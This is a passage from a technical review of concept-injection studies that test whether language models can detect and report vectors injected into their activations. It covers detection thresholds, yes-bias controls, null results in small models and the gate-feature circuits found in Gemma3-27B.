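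Changing the injection layer also changes the representation being injected, because researchers usually take the concept vector from that same layer. Lindsey acknowledges that a layer may do well because it represents the concept well, because later layers make good use of it, or both. Another of his experiments suggests that representations differ with depth. He asked Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was closer than when he told them not to think about the word, and this difference typically arose in the second half of the model and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1, the match returned to baseline by the last layer. A concept vector from a middle layer may therefore represent something the model is thinking about, while one from the last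 layers may be closer to a tendency to output the word.

An injected vector's size relative to the residual stream changes between layers because every layer adds to the stream, which usually makes it longer. Hahami and colleagues use vectors of length 1, so α = 5 adds a vector of length 5 at any layer, which is relatively smaller when the stream is longer. This fits their best results for single concepts, which include perfect accuracy at α = 2 in layers 0 and 1 and at α = 5 in layer 2. It could also explain part of the failure in later layers. If the stream is more than four times as long at layer 11 as at layer 2, then even α = 20 at layer 11 is smaller relative to the stream than α = 5 at layer 2. Neither Lindsey nor Macar and colleagues rescale their vectors, which may grow along with the stream, so the relative size may vary less in their studies.

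The number of remaining layers can't explain all the profiles. It fits Llama 3.1 8B, and it may fit Qwen, where an injection at L80 leaves only 13 layers. But the detection rate of Llama 3.1 405B drops to 4.3% at L70, where 55 layers remain (or about 37, if the labels are percentages), far more than the 10 to 15 that the small Llama model needed to find a sentence. In Gemma 2 9B, an injection at 25% depth leaves three quarters of the layers, but detection was still degenerate after Rivera and Africa had trained the model for the task. If successive layers turn the injected vectors towards a shared "detection" direction, as Macar and colleagues report of these fine-tuned models, more layers should help, so the failure at 25% must have some other cause, such as a poor concept vector or a trace of the injection that fades too soon.

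### One threshold for each model, layer and question

The best layer for injection depends on what the model is asked, even with the same model and concept vectors. Lindsey wrote a word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often if Lindsey injected the "bread" vector over an earlier sentence, but not if he injected it only after the word, over the question about it. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. The layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for detecting an injected thought, had no such effect.

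A detection threshold therefore depends on the model, the layer and the question. The published profiles give the rate of reports at each layer, either at one strength or averaged over several, so they don't measure thresholds. Suppose an early layer had a threshold of 2 and a late layer a threshold of 6, like "garlic" and "silk" in the invented example. At strength 3, the model would seem almost unable to detect late injections, but at strength 10, if it stayed coherent, it would report 96% of them. To find such a difference, researchers would have to test a range of strengths at each layer.

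Several further comparisons would help to separate the causes:

- Relative size: researchers could scale each vector to the length of the residual stream at its layer, as Rubin and colleagues and Zou and colleagues do, and repeat the sweep. Any difference in threshold that disappears was due to the scale.
- Representation: they could take vectors from layers 20 and 37 of Gemma3-27B and inject each of them at both layers, with the same relative length. If the vector from layer 37 worked better at both, the quality of the representation would matter. If both vectors worked better at layer 37, the explanation would lie in the later processing. A failure in the foreign layer would be harder to interpret, since the same direction can mean different things at different depths.
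- Remaining layers: removing layers would change the model itself. Hahami and colleagues suggest studying models that run through the same layers repeatedly. In such a model, a researcher could keep the vector and the injection layer fixed and vary only the number of passes that follow.
- Model and question: the early peak in Llama 3.1 8B comes from the ten-sentence task, and the later peak in Gemma3-27B from a question about injected thoughts. Giving Gemma3-27B the ten-sentence task would separate the effect of the model from that of the question.

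## Does "yes" mean that the model detected something?

The detection rate measures how often a model says "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought, but an injection could make "yes" more likely without the model detecting anything. A large added vector disturbs the activations from which the model computes every answer. If the disturbance happens to favour "yes", the model will claim to detect an injected thought, but it will also be more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The apparent detection threshold would then be only the strength at which this bias overcomes the model's usual "no".

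Such a yes-bias would produce the same kind of curve as detection. Let b be the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit without an injection, and Δ(α) the amount by which an injection of strength α changes this difference. If the model chooses only between these two words, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Δ(α)))

With b = −4, the model says yes on 2% of control trials. The probability of a yes rises to 50% when Δ(α) is 4 and 98% when it is 8. This curve is S-shaped and starts near zero, even though nothing in the formula depends on what the question is about. To separate detection from a bias toward saying yes, researchers have to inject the same vectors while asking the model a different question.

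### The same shift on every question

Hahami and colleagues found the clearest case of a shift that doesn't depend on the question in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no. Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The net signal (the shift on the injection question minus the shift on the factual questions) averaged −0.01 logits.

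| Injection layer | Shift on the injection question | Shift on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The table gives averages over the five strengths. "Yes-bias" describes only the early layers, because from layer 8 onwards injection pushed the model slightly towards "no" on average, again on both kinds of question.

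Even the largest shifts would rarely have produced a "yes". At layer 0 and α = 5, the answer to the injection question shifted toward "yes" by 3.19 logits, too little to overcome the baseline of −3.96. Hahami and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.3% for this setting because they measure each answer against the model's baseline. Their experiment shows that a shift in the logits does not prove detection, but it is less informative about models such as Gemma3-27B, which answer "yes" to many injections. It also does not show that Llama 3.1 8B lacks information about the injection, since the model can pick out the injected sentence from ten.

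The near-perfect match is also not typical of other models. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar test on 14 open-weight models from five families. The shift on the injection question minus the shift on factual questions averaged about 0.01 logits, but it was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion. The average is close to zero only because large differences in both directions cancel. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.14 to +0.16, is too narrow to reflect this variation, so it is little guide to a model outside the sample.

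The post attributes the shifts to a loss of confidence. Injections tend to move the logit difference towards zero, so a firm "no" moves towards "yes", and a firm "yes" should move towards "no". The author tested this by reversing the questions, for example to "Is the Earth round?" A bias towards "yes" should have strengthened the "yes", but the injections weakened it in several models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In the smallest Gemma model, however, the injections moved answers to the reversed questions further towards "yes".

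If loss of confidence only shrinks the logit difference towards zero, it can bring the probability of "yes" close to 50% but never above it, whereas a yes-bias has no such limit. Gemma3-27B reported 55 of 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials at strength 4, so loss of confidence can't be the whole explanation for that model.

In a reply to the post, a *Latent Introspection* author said that the post's vectors stay on while the model answers, which adds noise to the logits. *Latent Introspection* injects the vector only over an earlier part of the conversation and switches it off before the question. The vector then can't push the answer directly, but the trace it leaves in the earlier tokens could still bias the model towards "yes".

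### Causal bypassing

Yes-bias is an instance of a wider problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In causal bypassing, an intervention changes an internal state and also causes the model to report the change correctly, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, the same training data could teach a model to take risks and separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking. The model's self-description is then true, but it does not depend on its tendency to take risks.

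Morris and Plunkett say the thought-injection experiment is the only one they know of that effectively rules out causal bypassing. Their claim depends on the yes-or-no question, because an urge to say "dust" would not by itself make the model answer "yes". A bias toward answering "yes" would produce that answer, so the experiment rules out bypassing only as far as its controls rule out such a bias.

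### Controls in larger models

During injections, Claude Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often to Lindsey's unrelated questions, which it normally answers with "no". This rules out a very large bias toward "yes" but not a smaller one, because Lindsey counted answers and did not measure logits. Suppose an injection raises the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 5 on every question. If the injection question starts at −4, its rate of "yes" rises from 2% to 73%, but if a factual question starts at −12, its rate rises from practically zero to 0.1%, which is too rare to notice in 50 trials.

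Another of Lindsey's results gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. He asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. At the best layer and strength 2, injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, although only two replies suggested introspective awareness. If the whole increase was bias, the bias was about 1.1 logits. With the standard prompt, the model's true false-positive rate is probably below 3%. The same shift would raise 3% to about 8%, well short of the introspection rate of 20%. However, the samples are small, and the shift could plausibly be as large as 2 logits, which would give 19%. It is also harder to rule out that injections make the model less confident, because a loss of confidence would move firm answers further than hesitant ones.

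Lindsey also considered a less direct way a vector might produce a false "yes". If the "dust" vector makes the model inclined to talk about dust, claiming to detect an injected thought would be the easiest way to mention it. He therefore changed the prompt to say that if the model detected nothing, it should "tell me about a concept of your choice". Opus 4.1 could now mention dust after either answer, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. If the inclination to mention the concept had caused all the successes, the rate should have dropped much further. The inclination could still have caused some of them, since a drop of ten percentage points can easily go undetected in samples of this size.

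*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* has the most varied controls. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a yes-bias with blunt factual questions. They then wrote questions that resemble the injection prompt more closely but whose correct answer is also no. These included whether another model has received an injection, whether the researcher has given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. With injections at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen3-235B claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and said yes to the cow question in 16.3% of coherent replies.

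At many layers, Qwen said yes as often about another model as about itself. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to a yes-bias specific to this kind of prompt. But at the best layers, Qwen said yes to the injection question more often than to any of the control questions. At L30, its detection rate averaged 53.9% across all injection strengths. They chose these layers partly because Qwen rarely said yes about another model there, which favours a gap between that control and the injection question. The gaps between the injection question and the controls about hands and the cow are therefore better evidence of detection.

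Qwen made no false claims in 30 trials without a vector, but its answers to the control questions show that the vector itself causes some. Suppose the detection rate at some strength is 55%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, d′ would be 2.5. If the 29% from the question about hands better estimates how often the vector alone produces a "yes", d′ is only 0.7. The correction also affects thresholds, because the floor of the psychometric function may rise with strength. Researchers would have to ask the control questions at every strength and measure the detection threshold against that floor.

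A "yes" to a control question may still involve some detection. If the model detects that something is odd but not what it is, it may say "yes" to a question about any odd event, such as an injection into another model or a feeling of having hands. In that case, the control questions show that a "yes" is not specific to the injection, but not that the model detected nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer on trials where the models coherently denied an injection. This avoids the problem with counting answers. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without a vector, an increase of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. On plain factual questions, injections lowered the ratio substantially. A general yes-bias should have raised it in both cases. Of all these controls, this one provides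 the strongest evidence against a general yes-bias in large open-weight models, although a ratio in the middle layers isn't an answer.

### An altered activation or an altered text?

Even if "yes" reflects detection, the model may have detected only that something is unusual. *Introspection or entropy?* asked models whether they detected a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", while injecting a very different concept, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the word and the concept matched. The paper counts this against introspection, but a model that noticed a disturbance without recognising its content would give the same result. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of the injected concept, which fits this explanation.

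Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish altered activations from altered input. The standard experiment can't show this, because its only unusual trials are the ones with an injection. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt began with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". The models first had to choose between an injected thought and no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude, with very few false positives on ordinary control trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also classified the prompts with the added instruction as injected thoughts.

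Neither of these two answers fits a manipulated text well, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with a third option for textual manipulation. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and chose internal injection too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma3-27B had largely reproduced Claude's pattern with two options, but it too failed with three.

The results with two options are evidence against a pure yes-bias, because the manipulated text led models to claim an injection when no vector had been injected. They suggest that the models respond to irregularity from any source. The failure with three options is harder to interpret. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so a model could recognise it without access to its activations. A model that failed to do so may not have understood the options.

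Larger models may be harder to mislead with text. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the prewritten "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread.", Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B still reported no injections on trials without a vector. The two studies do not conflict, because one stray word is a much milder manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because nobody outside Anthropic can access their activations.

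Singh and colleagues do not require a model to know the source of a disturbance to count as introspective. A system could represent its own state correctly without knowing whether a vector or a sentence caused it. But if "yes" means only that something is unusual, the detection threshold measures how much irregularity it takes for the model to answer "yes", and an unusual prompt could supply some of it.

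### Eight models that did not report interventions

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara reports a null result from more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model receives an ordinary benchmark question, such as one on arithmetic or general knowledge. Ferrara alters the activations while the model processes the prompt, and asks it whether its computation has changed. The interventions set activations to zero, scale them, add noise or replace them with other activations, mostly in the residual stream at layer 16. None of them adds a concept vector. In sham runs, the model gets the same questions without intervention.

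Ferrara measures discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial has a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials. Ferrara also ran an equivalence test to determine how large an effect is still compatible with the data, and found that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

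This tight limit applies only to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. The comparison of all eight models has 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. It also shows no discrimination overall (d′ = 0.00, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.04), but the estimates for single models are unstable. Mistral's d′ fell from 0.54 to 0.37 when the last six pairs were added, and was 0.02 in the large sample. In a further 19,520 measurements on three models, Ferrara varied the layer from 8 to 31 and altered attention heads and other internal components, and again found no clear discrimination.

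The interventions left a trace that the models could have used in principle. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations, to separate intervention runs from sham runs. At layer 16, it correctly classified 95.8% of new cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. At the later layers Ferrara tested, it made no errors on 48 cases. However, the probe was trained on 144 labelled examples and the models had no such training, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the models could put the same information into words.

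Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 examples with an intervention and 400 without. The fine-tuned copy then correctly classified all 100 new interventions and all 100 sham trials. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest value Ferrara's formula can give for 100 trials of each kind. The test can therefore register successful reports, at least for the kind of intervention used in training.

The null result still doesn't establish that the original models had no sensitivity. With plain yes-or-no answers, AUROC depends only on the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

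AUROC = ½ + (H − F) / 2

An AUROC of 0.5007 means that H exceeded F by 0.14 percentage points. In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change on either kind of trial, while Mistral-7B reported one on 95% of intervention trials and 90% of sham trials. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has an extreme criterion, so H and F are almost equal even if the evidence inside the model differs between intervention and sham trials. Its answers are therefore a poor measure of its sensitivity.

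Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings suggest that it had some evidence of the intervention. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 in sham runs. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72). If the evidence is normally distributed with equal noise, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Ferrara notes that this was the largest of eight estimates, with no correction for multiple comparisons, but considers the effect in Qwen established.

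Qwen may be less confident because it noticed the intervention, but the loss-of-confidence explanation also predicts this drop. If that explanation is right, Qwen would be less sure of unrelated answers too. Ferrara could test this by asking how confident Qwen is in an obvious fact after the same intervention.

Some of the smaller models did respond to another kind of disturbance, a random direction that Ferrara applied at the same site as a control. Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0% of these trials, compared with 6.7% of trials with the main intervention and 4.5% of sham trials. Microsoft's Phi-4 also reported a change more often with the random direction (58.0%) than with the main intervention (29.5%). Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general. A yes-bias could produce the same figures, but they do show that these models' reports vary with the type of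 intervention.

### What could explain the different results?

Ferrara's experiment differs from the injection studies in model size, intervention and prompt. Any of these differences could explain why Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma3-27B report some injections while Ferrara's models do not report the interventions.

Model size may explain why some models give clearer positive results than others, but the evidence is mixed. The open-weight models with the clearest positive results have between 27 and 405 billion parameters. However, *Introspection or entropy?* found no simple benefit of size across its 14 models. The injection question had a large advantage over factual questions in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a large disadvantage in the 32-billion-parameter one. The size explanation is untested for Ferrara's interventions, because the study includes no model above 15 billion parameters.

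Ferrara's study also did not test concept vectors, the form of intervention that matters most here. Setting activations to zero or scaling them distorts what is already there, while a concept vector adds a pattern that the model itself produces in other contexts. Ferrara's results with random directions show that different disturbances can lead to different rates of reports. Strength could matter too, since most of the models received the main intervention at a single strength, which may have been below their detection thresholds.

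Ferrara's interventions also end before the model writes its answer, whereas Lindsey's continue. This difference is less likely to explain the null result, because detection rates in Qwen3-235B hardly changed when Lederman and Mahowald removed the vector before the answer.

There is some direct evidence that the prompt affects the replies. When Lindsey asked only about "anything unusual", without explaining the experiment, the share of replies suggesting introspective awareness fell from about 20% to 4%. Ferrara asks directly about a change in the computation, but attaches the question to an unrelated benchmark task and requires the answer in a fixed data format. No one has tested whether Lindsey's standard prompt would make the smaller models report Ferrara's interventions.

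An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B could separate these explanations. It would test concept vectors and Ferrara's interventions at several strengths, with Lindsey's prompt and with Ferrara's, and include unrelated questions in every condition. If the model reported concept vectors but not Ferrara's interventions, its size could not explain the null result. If it reported both with Lindsey's prompt and neither with Ferrara's, the prompt would be the likely cause. If it reported nothing in any condition, repeating the experiment on Gemma3-27B would show whether a larger model reports Ferrara's interventions or only concept vectors.

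## What inside the model decides whether an injection is reported?

When researchers inject "trees" into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 and strength 4, the model reports an injection on 97% of trials. It never reports one for "monuments" at the same layer and strength, so the difference must come from something besides strength. Macar and colleagues looked for the cause first in the concept vectors and then in the layers that process them. They found a set of internal features that favour the answer "No" and become less active as an injection gets stronger. The further these features' activity falls, the more likely the model is to report an injection.

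### Which concepts go unreported

Macar and colleagues divided their 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 "successes" and 258 "failures". They chose 32% because this cut-off made it easiest for a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from the concept vectors alone. The classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two groups) was 75.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the vectors contain some information about whether the model will report them. The cut-off has no significance beyond this. A concept with a detection rate of 31% counts as a failure, even though that is above the median rate of 30%.

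The concepts with the highest detection rates tend to be concrete and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts the model never reported include abstract ones, such as karma and skepticism, but also ordinary objects, such as pillows and silk. The ranking of concepts by detection rate stayed fairly stable when the trial number in the prompt changed, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the new and old rankings. When the model reported an injection, it named the right concept 66.1% of the time for concepts with a detection rate of at least 90%, and 46.9% of the time for those with low rates.

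Claude Opus 4.1 seems to show the opposite pattern. Lindsey compared several categories of words at strength 2 and found that the model did best on abstract nouns, such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", with some successes in every category. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lindsey measured the introspection rate, and some categories may be easier to name. Still, they don't support a general rule that abstract concepts are harder to detect.

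Vector length does not explain why some concepts are reported more often than others. Gemma3-27B reported concepts with longer vectors slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.15). Adjusting for the vectors' direction changed the sign of the correlation but left it just as weak.

They also measured how directly a vector promotes its own word in the output, which they call verbalizability. Its correlation with the detection rate was 0.37. But the detection rate did not rise when they turned the vectors of failed concepts towards the nearest directions that the model uses to score output words, so verbalizability does not itself make a vector easier to detect.

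### Does one direction explain the difference?

The direction of an injected vector affects whether a model reports the injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes concept injection in six models that process images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections but only 9% of injections with random vectors. It never reported an injection when there was none. It named the right concept in 3.3% of trials, so the direction can affect detection even when the model can rarely name the concept.

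The simplest explanation is that the model reports a concept if the concept's vector extends far enough along a single direction in activation space. Macar and colleagues tested the most obvious candidate, the mean-difference direction, which is the average success vector minus the average failure vector. They had found that the detection rate rises in an S-shaped curve along this direction.

The mean-difference direction appears to separate factual content from uncertainty. The model's activations are closer to the success end when it reads prompts about code, science or concrete objects, and closer to the failure end for abstract concepts, self-corrections and questions about its own identity. Injecting the direction into ordinary conversations made the replies more assertive and less cautious. This suggests a possible yes-bias, in which the model reports "trees" more often than "monuments"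 only because the "trees" vector makes it more assertive.

To test this, the researchers split each concept vector into the part along the mean-difference direction (its projection) and the remainder. They replaced one part with the corresponding part of a concept vector from the other group. If only the projection mattered, swapping it would reverse the two groups' detection rates, and swapping the remainder would change nothing.

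| Injected vector | Detection rate, successes | Detection rate, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Each swap closed between 38% and 47% of the 57.3-percentage-point gap between the groups. The projection and the remainder therefore matter to a similar degree, and a bias along this one direction could explain only part of the difference between concepts.

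The researchers repeated the swaps with another direction, fitted to predict the detection rate as well as possible. Swapping the projection onto this direction lowered the rate for successes from 65.3% to 49.6%, while swapping the remainder lowered it to 31.6%. This direction therefore had less effect on detection than the difference between the averages, even though it predicted detection better.

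A second experiment used pairs of concepts. For concepts A and B, the researchers injected A − B in some trials and B − A in others. These vectors point in opposite directions, so if a report depended on how far a vector extends along a single direction, the model could detect at most one of them. But it detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of successes, compared with 3.2% of pairs of failures.

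This agrees with Lindsey's finding that negated concept vectors work about as well as the originals, but also qualifies it, because the model detected both vectors in fewer than a quarter of the pairs of successes. The sign therefore usually still makes a difference. But when the researchers removed the mean-difference direction from the success vectors and extracted the three main directions of what was left, each of the three triggered reports with either sign. Judging by the words and concepts at their ends, these directions run from casual to formal, from concrete to abstract and from emotions to careers.

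### Locating the computation

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each token position separately. To test which parts matter for detection, Macar and colleagues injected a concept and replaced the output of one part with that part's average output on trials without an injection.

The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect. Replacing its output lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output significantly raised the rate when the researchers copied it from an injection trial into a run without an injection. Layer 45 stood out even when they injected the vector at layer 29 instead of layer 37, so its importance does not depend on a fixed distance from the injection. But the model can still report many injections without this MLP's usual response.

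An MLP's activations are hard to interpret directly because each one can contribute to many unrelated patterns. The researchers therefore used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate an MLP's output. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and reconstructs the output as a sum of contributions from features, about 262,000 per layer. Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the current input, and a fixed output direction, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

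Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Feature L45 F9959 (number 9,959 in layer 45) activates most strongly on words just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO".

The fixed output direction also makes it possible to calculate how much a feature pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No":

contribution = activation × w · (u_Yes − u_No)

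Here w is the feature's output direction, u_Yes and u_No are the directions the model uses to score the two words, and the dot is the scalar product. A negative result means the feature pushes the model towards "No". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative contributions as candidate gates, and L45 F9959 ranked first.

### From injected vector to answer

The circuit that the researchers propose has two stages:

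1. The injected vector activates features in the layers just after the injection. These are the evidence carriers, and their activation rises steadily with injection strength.
2. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which lie in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gates are active and push the answer towards "No". As their activation falls, this push weakens and the model can answer "yes".

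The activation of L45 F9959 is highest without an injection and falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. Its correlation with the size of the injection is −0.851. Two other highly ranked gates, L45 F74631 and L50 F167, follow the same pattern.

A single transcoder feature cannot produce this shape on its own, because its activation depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. As the injected vector gets longer in one direction, the activation can rise or fall, but it cannot peak in the middle. The evidence carriers make this peak possible. If some carriers respond to a vector and others to its opposite, and all of them suppress the gate, the gate's activation falls on both sides of zero.

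Lindsey suggested a similar mechanism before anyone had traced the circuit. The model detects some concepts better than others, so he reasoned that it might have an anomaly detector that works only along certain directions, perhaps with one neuron for each. The evidence carriers resemble these neurons, but they are far more numerous and only some are specific to a subject. One of the main carriers for "granite" responds to geological terms, and one of those for "constellations" responds to astronomy. Others respond to several concepts and, in ordinary text, to interjections and informal transitions.

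To check that the carriers suppress the gate, the researchers returned them to their normal activity during injections at strength 4. For six example concepts, the activation of the gate, L45 F9959, roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Doing the same with features that had little connection to the gate made almost no difference. The carriers also suppressed the gate for "monuments", which the model never reports. The suppression was weaker for concepts with low detection rates, so the researchers suggest that the model misses a concept when its carriers do not suppress the gates enough.

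### What happens when researchers "ablate" a gate

In the main causal test of the gates, Macar and colleagues ablated them, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This result is easy to misread because "ablating" a component often means removing it, and removing features that favour "No" should make the model say yes more often.

The explanation is that they did not remove the gates but reset them to their uninjected activity. For each gate, they added the following correction to the output of the MLP:

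Δ = (T − F) × w

F is the gate's activation during the injection, T is its target activation and w is its output direction. For an ablation, T is the activation on the same prompt without an injection. Suppose a gate's activation is 10 without an injection and 3 with one. Then T − F is 7, and the correction restores the part of the push towards "No" that the injection had taken away. To remove the gate entirely, the researchers would have had to set T to 0. That would take away the remaining 3 units and should favour "yes".

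The fall to 10.1% therefore shows that most reports depend on the injection suppressing the gates. Without that suppression, about three quarters of the reports disappear, even though the injected vector is still there. The researchers also ran the reverse test, copying the gates' activations from injection trials into runs without an injection. The table compares these results with those from the same two tests on evidence carriers. All four tests used 100 randomly selected concepts with 10 trials each.

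| Features | Reset during an injection | Copied into runs without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | Detection rate falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Detection rate reaches up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (up to 441,000) | Detection rate falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | Detection rate reaches about 10.5% |

Suppressing the gates is thus enough to cause some false reports, but fewer reports than a real injection produces, so the injection must also influence the answer in other ways. Each carrier contributes only a small part of the evidence. Resetting only the highest-ranked carriers had a modest effect on the detection rate, and matching the effect of fewer than 200 gates required resetting hundreds of thousands of carriers.

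The gates matter less for naming the concept. Resetting them lowered the forced identification rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers lowered it to 38.3%, possibly because some carriers represent the injected concept.

They also tested the 200 features that favour "Yes" most strongly. Resetting these did not noticeably change the detection rate, and copying them into runs without an injection produced almost no reports. Reports of injections therefore seem to come from a weaker "No" rather than a stronger "Yes".

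This is evidence against the simplest form of yes-bias, in which the vector directly activates features that promote "Yes", but other forms remain possible. The gates also respond to "no" in ordinary text, so an injection that suppresses them might also weaken the "No" to other questions. Measuring the same gates while the model answers an unrelated question, with and without an injection, would show how specific their response is.

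### How gradual evidence can produce a threshold

Nothing in this circuit needs to register that an injection has passed a particular strength. A threshold can arise because evidence that grows gradually has to overcome a default answer. A simplified model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let the combined activity of the gates be

G(α) = max(0, 10 − kα)

where k is the amount by which a concept's carriers suppress the gates for each unit of injection strength. Suppose that the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is 4 − G. Without an injection, the difference is −6 and the model says yes on 0.2% of trials. The table compares an easy concept, with k = 3, and a hard one, with k = 1.

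| Strength | Gate activity, easy concept | Detection rate, easy concept | Gate activity, hard concept | Detection rate, hard concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 7 | 5% | 9 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 6 | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 98% | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 98% | 2 | 88% |

The carriers' effect grows linearly with strength, but the detection rate for the easy concept jumps from 5% to 50% between strengths 1 and 2. For either concept, the rate reaches 50% when gate activity has fallen to 4, at a strength of 6/k, so the hard concept's threshold is three times as high. At strength 4, the model reports the easy concept almost every time and the hard one on about one trial in eight, although the carriers suppress the gates in both cases.

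The simplified model also gives a reason why the detection rate levels off. Gate activity cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, a stronger injection cannot weaken the "No" any further. In the table, the detection rate for the easy concept stays at 98%.

In this model, low sensitivity roughly corresponds to carriers that respond weakly to the concept, and a strict criterion roughly corresponds to gates that start out very active. If the gates started at 12 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 6/k to 8/k for every concept. Because the gates start at the same level for every concept in the same model and prompt, differences between concepts must come mainly from the carriers. The inverted V is much weaker in the base model, so the gates' starting level appears to depend on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

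The real circuit is more complicated than the simplified model. At strength 4, the activation of L45 F9959 lay between about 1,700 and 2,300 for all six example concepts, including "trees" and "monuments". A difference of at most about 600 in this gate accompanies a difference of 97 percentage points in the detection rate. Across the wider data, the gate's activation has a correlation of only −0.228 with detection, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The model's answer must therefore depend on many gates together, and probably also on other routes. The most direct test of the simplified model would be to measure the gates' combined activity at closely spaced strengths and compare it with the detection rate for each concept, but no one has yet done this.

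### Attention heads in the localization task

Zou and colleagues reached a different conclusion about three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When asked to locate an injection among ten tokens, the models relied on a group of attention heads in the middle layers to choose between naming a position and answering "none". Copying the outputs of 32 of these heads from a run without an injection into a run with one made the models answer "none" more often, and copying in the other direction made them name a position more often.

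They call these "gate heads". The heads' response to an injection favours a report, whereas the gate features in Gemma3-27B favour a denial until an injection suppresses them. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help to select the position. If the gate heads have the outputs they would have without an injection, the model often answers "none", even though the router heads still carry information about the position. So in this task, too, the model can fail to report an injection that it has information about.

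Gate heads also help explain why some concepts are easier to locate than others. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the closer the match, the more of that token's information (its value) it passes on. For concepts that the models located well, the injection changed the keys in a direction that better matched the query, and the values in a direction that had more effect on the head's output. The sizes of these changes differed less between easy and hard concepts, so direction seems to matter more than size, as in Gemma3-27B. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in a preliminary test, so the comparison may understate the differences between concepts in general.

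In contrast, Macar and colleagues found that replacing whole attention layers hardly affected detection, and that no single head was critical. The tasks may explain the disagreement. A vector added to one earlier token can influence the answer only if attention carries its effects to the final token, but if the vector is also present at the final token, as in Lindsey's procedure, the MLPs there can respond to it directly. The methods may also contribute, because Zou and colleagues chose their heads as a group across several layers, and testing one head or layer at a time could miss such a group.

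### How much the circuit accounts for

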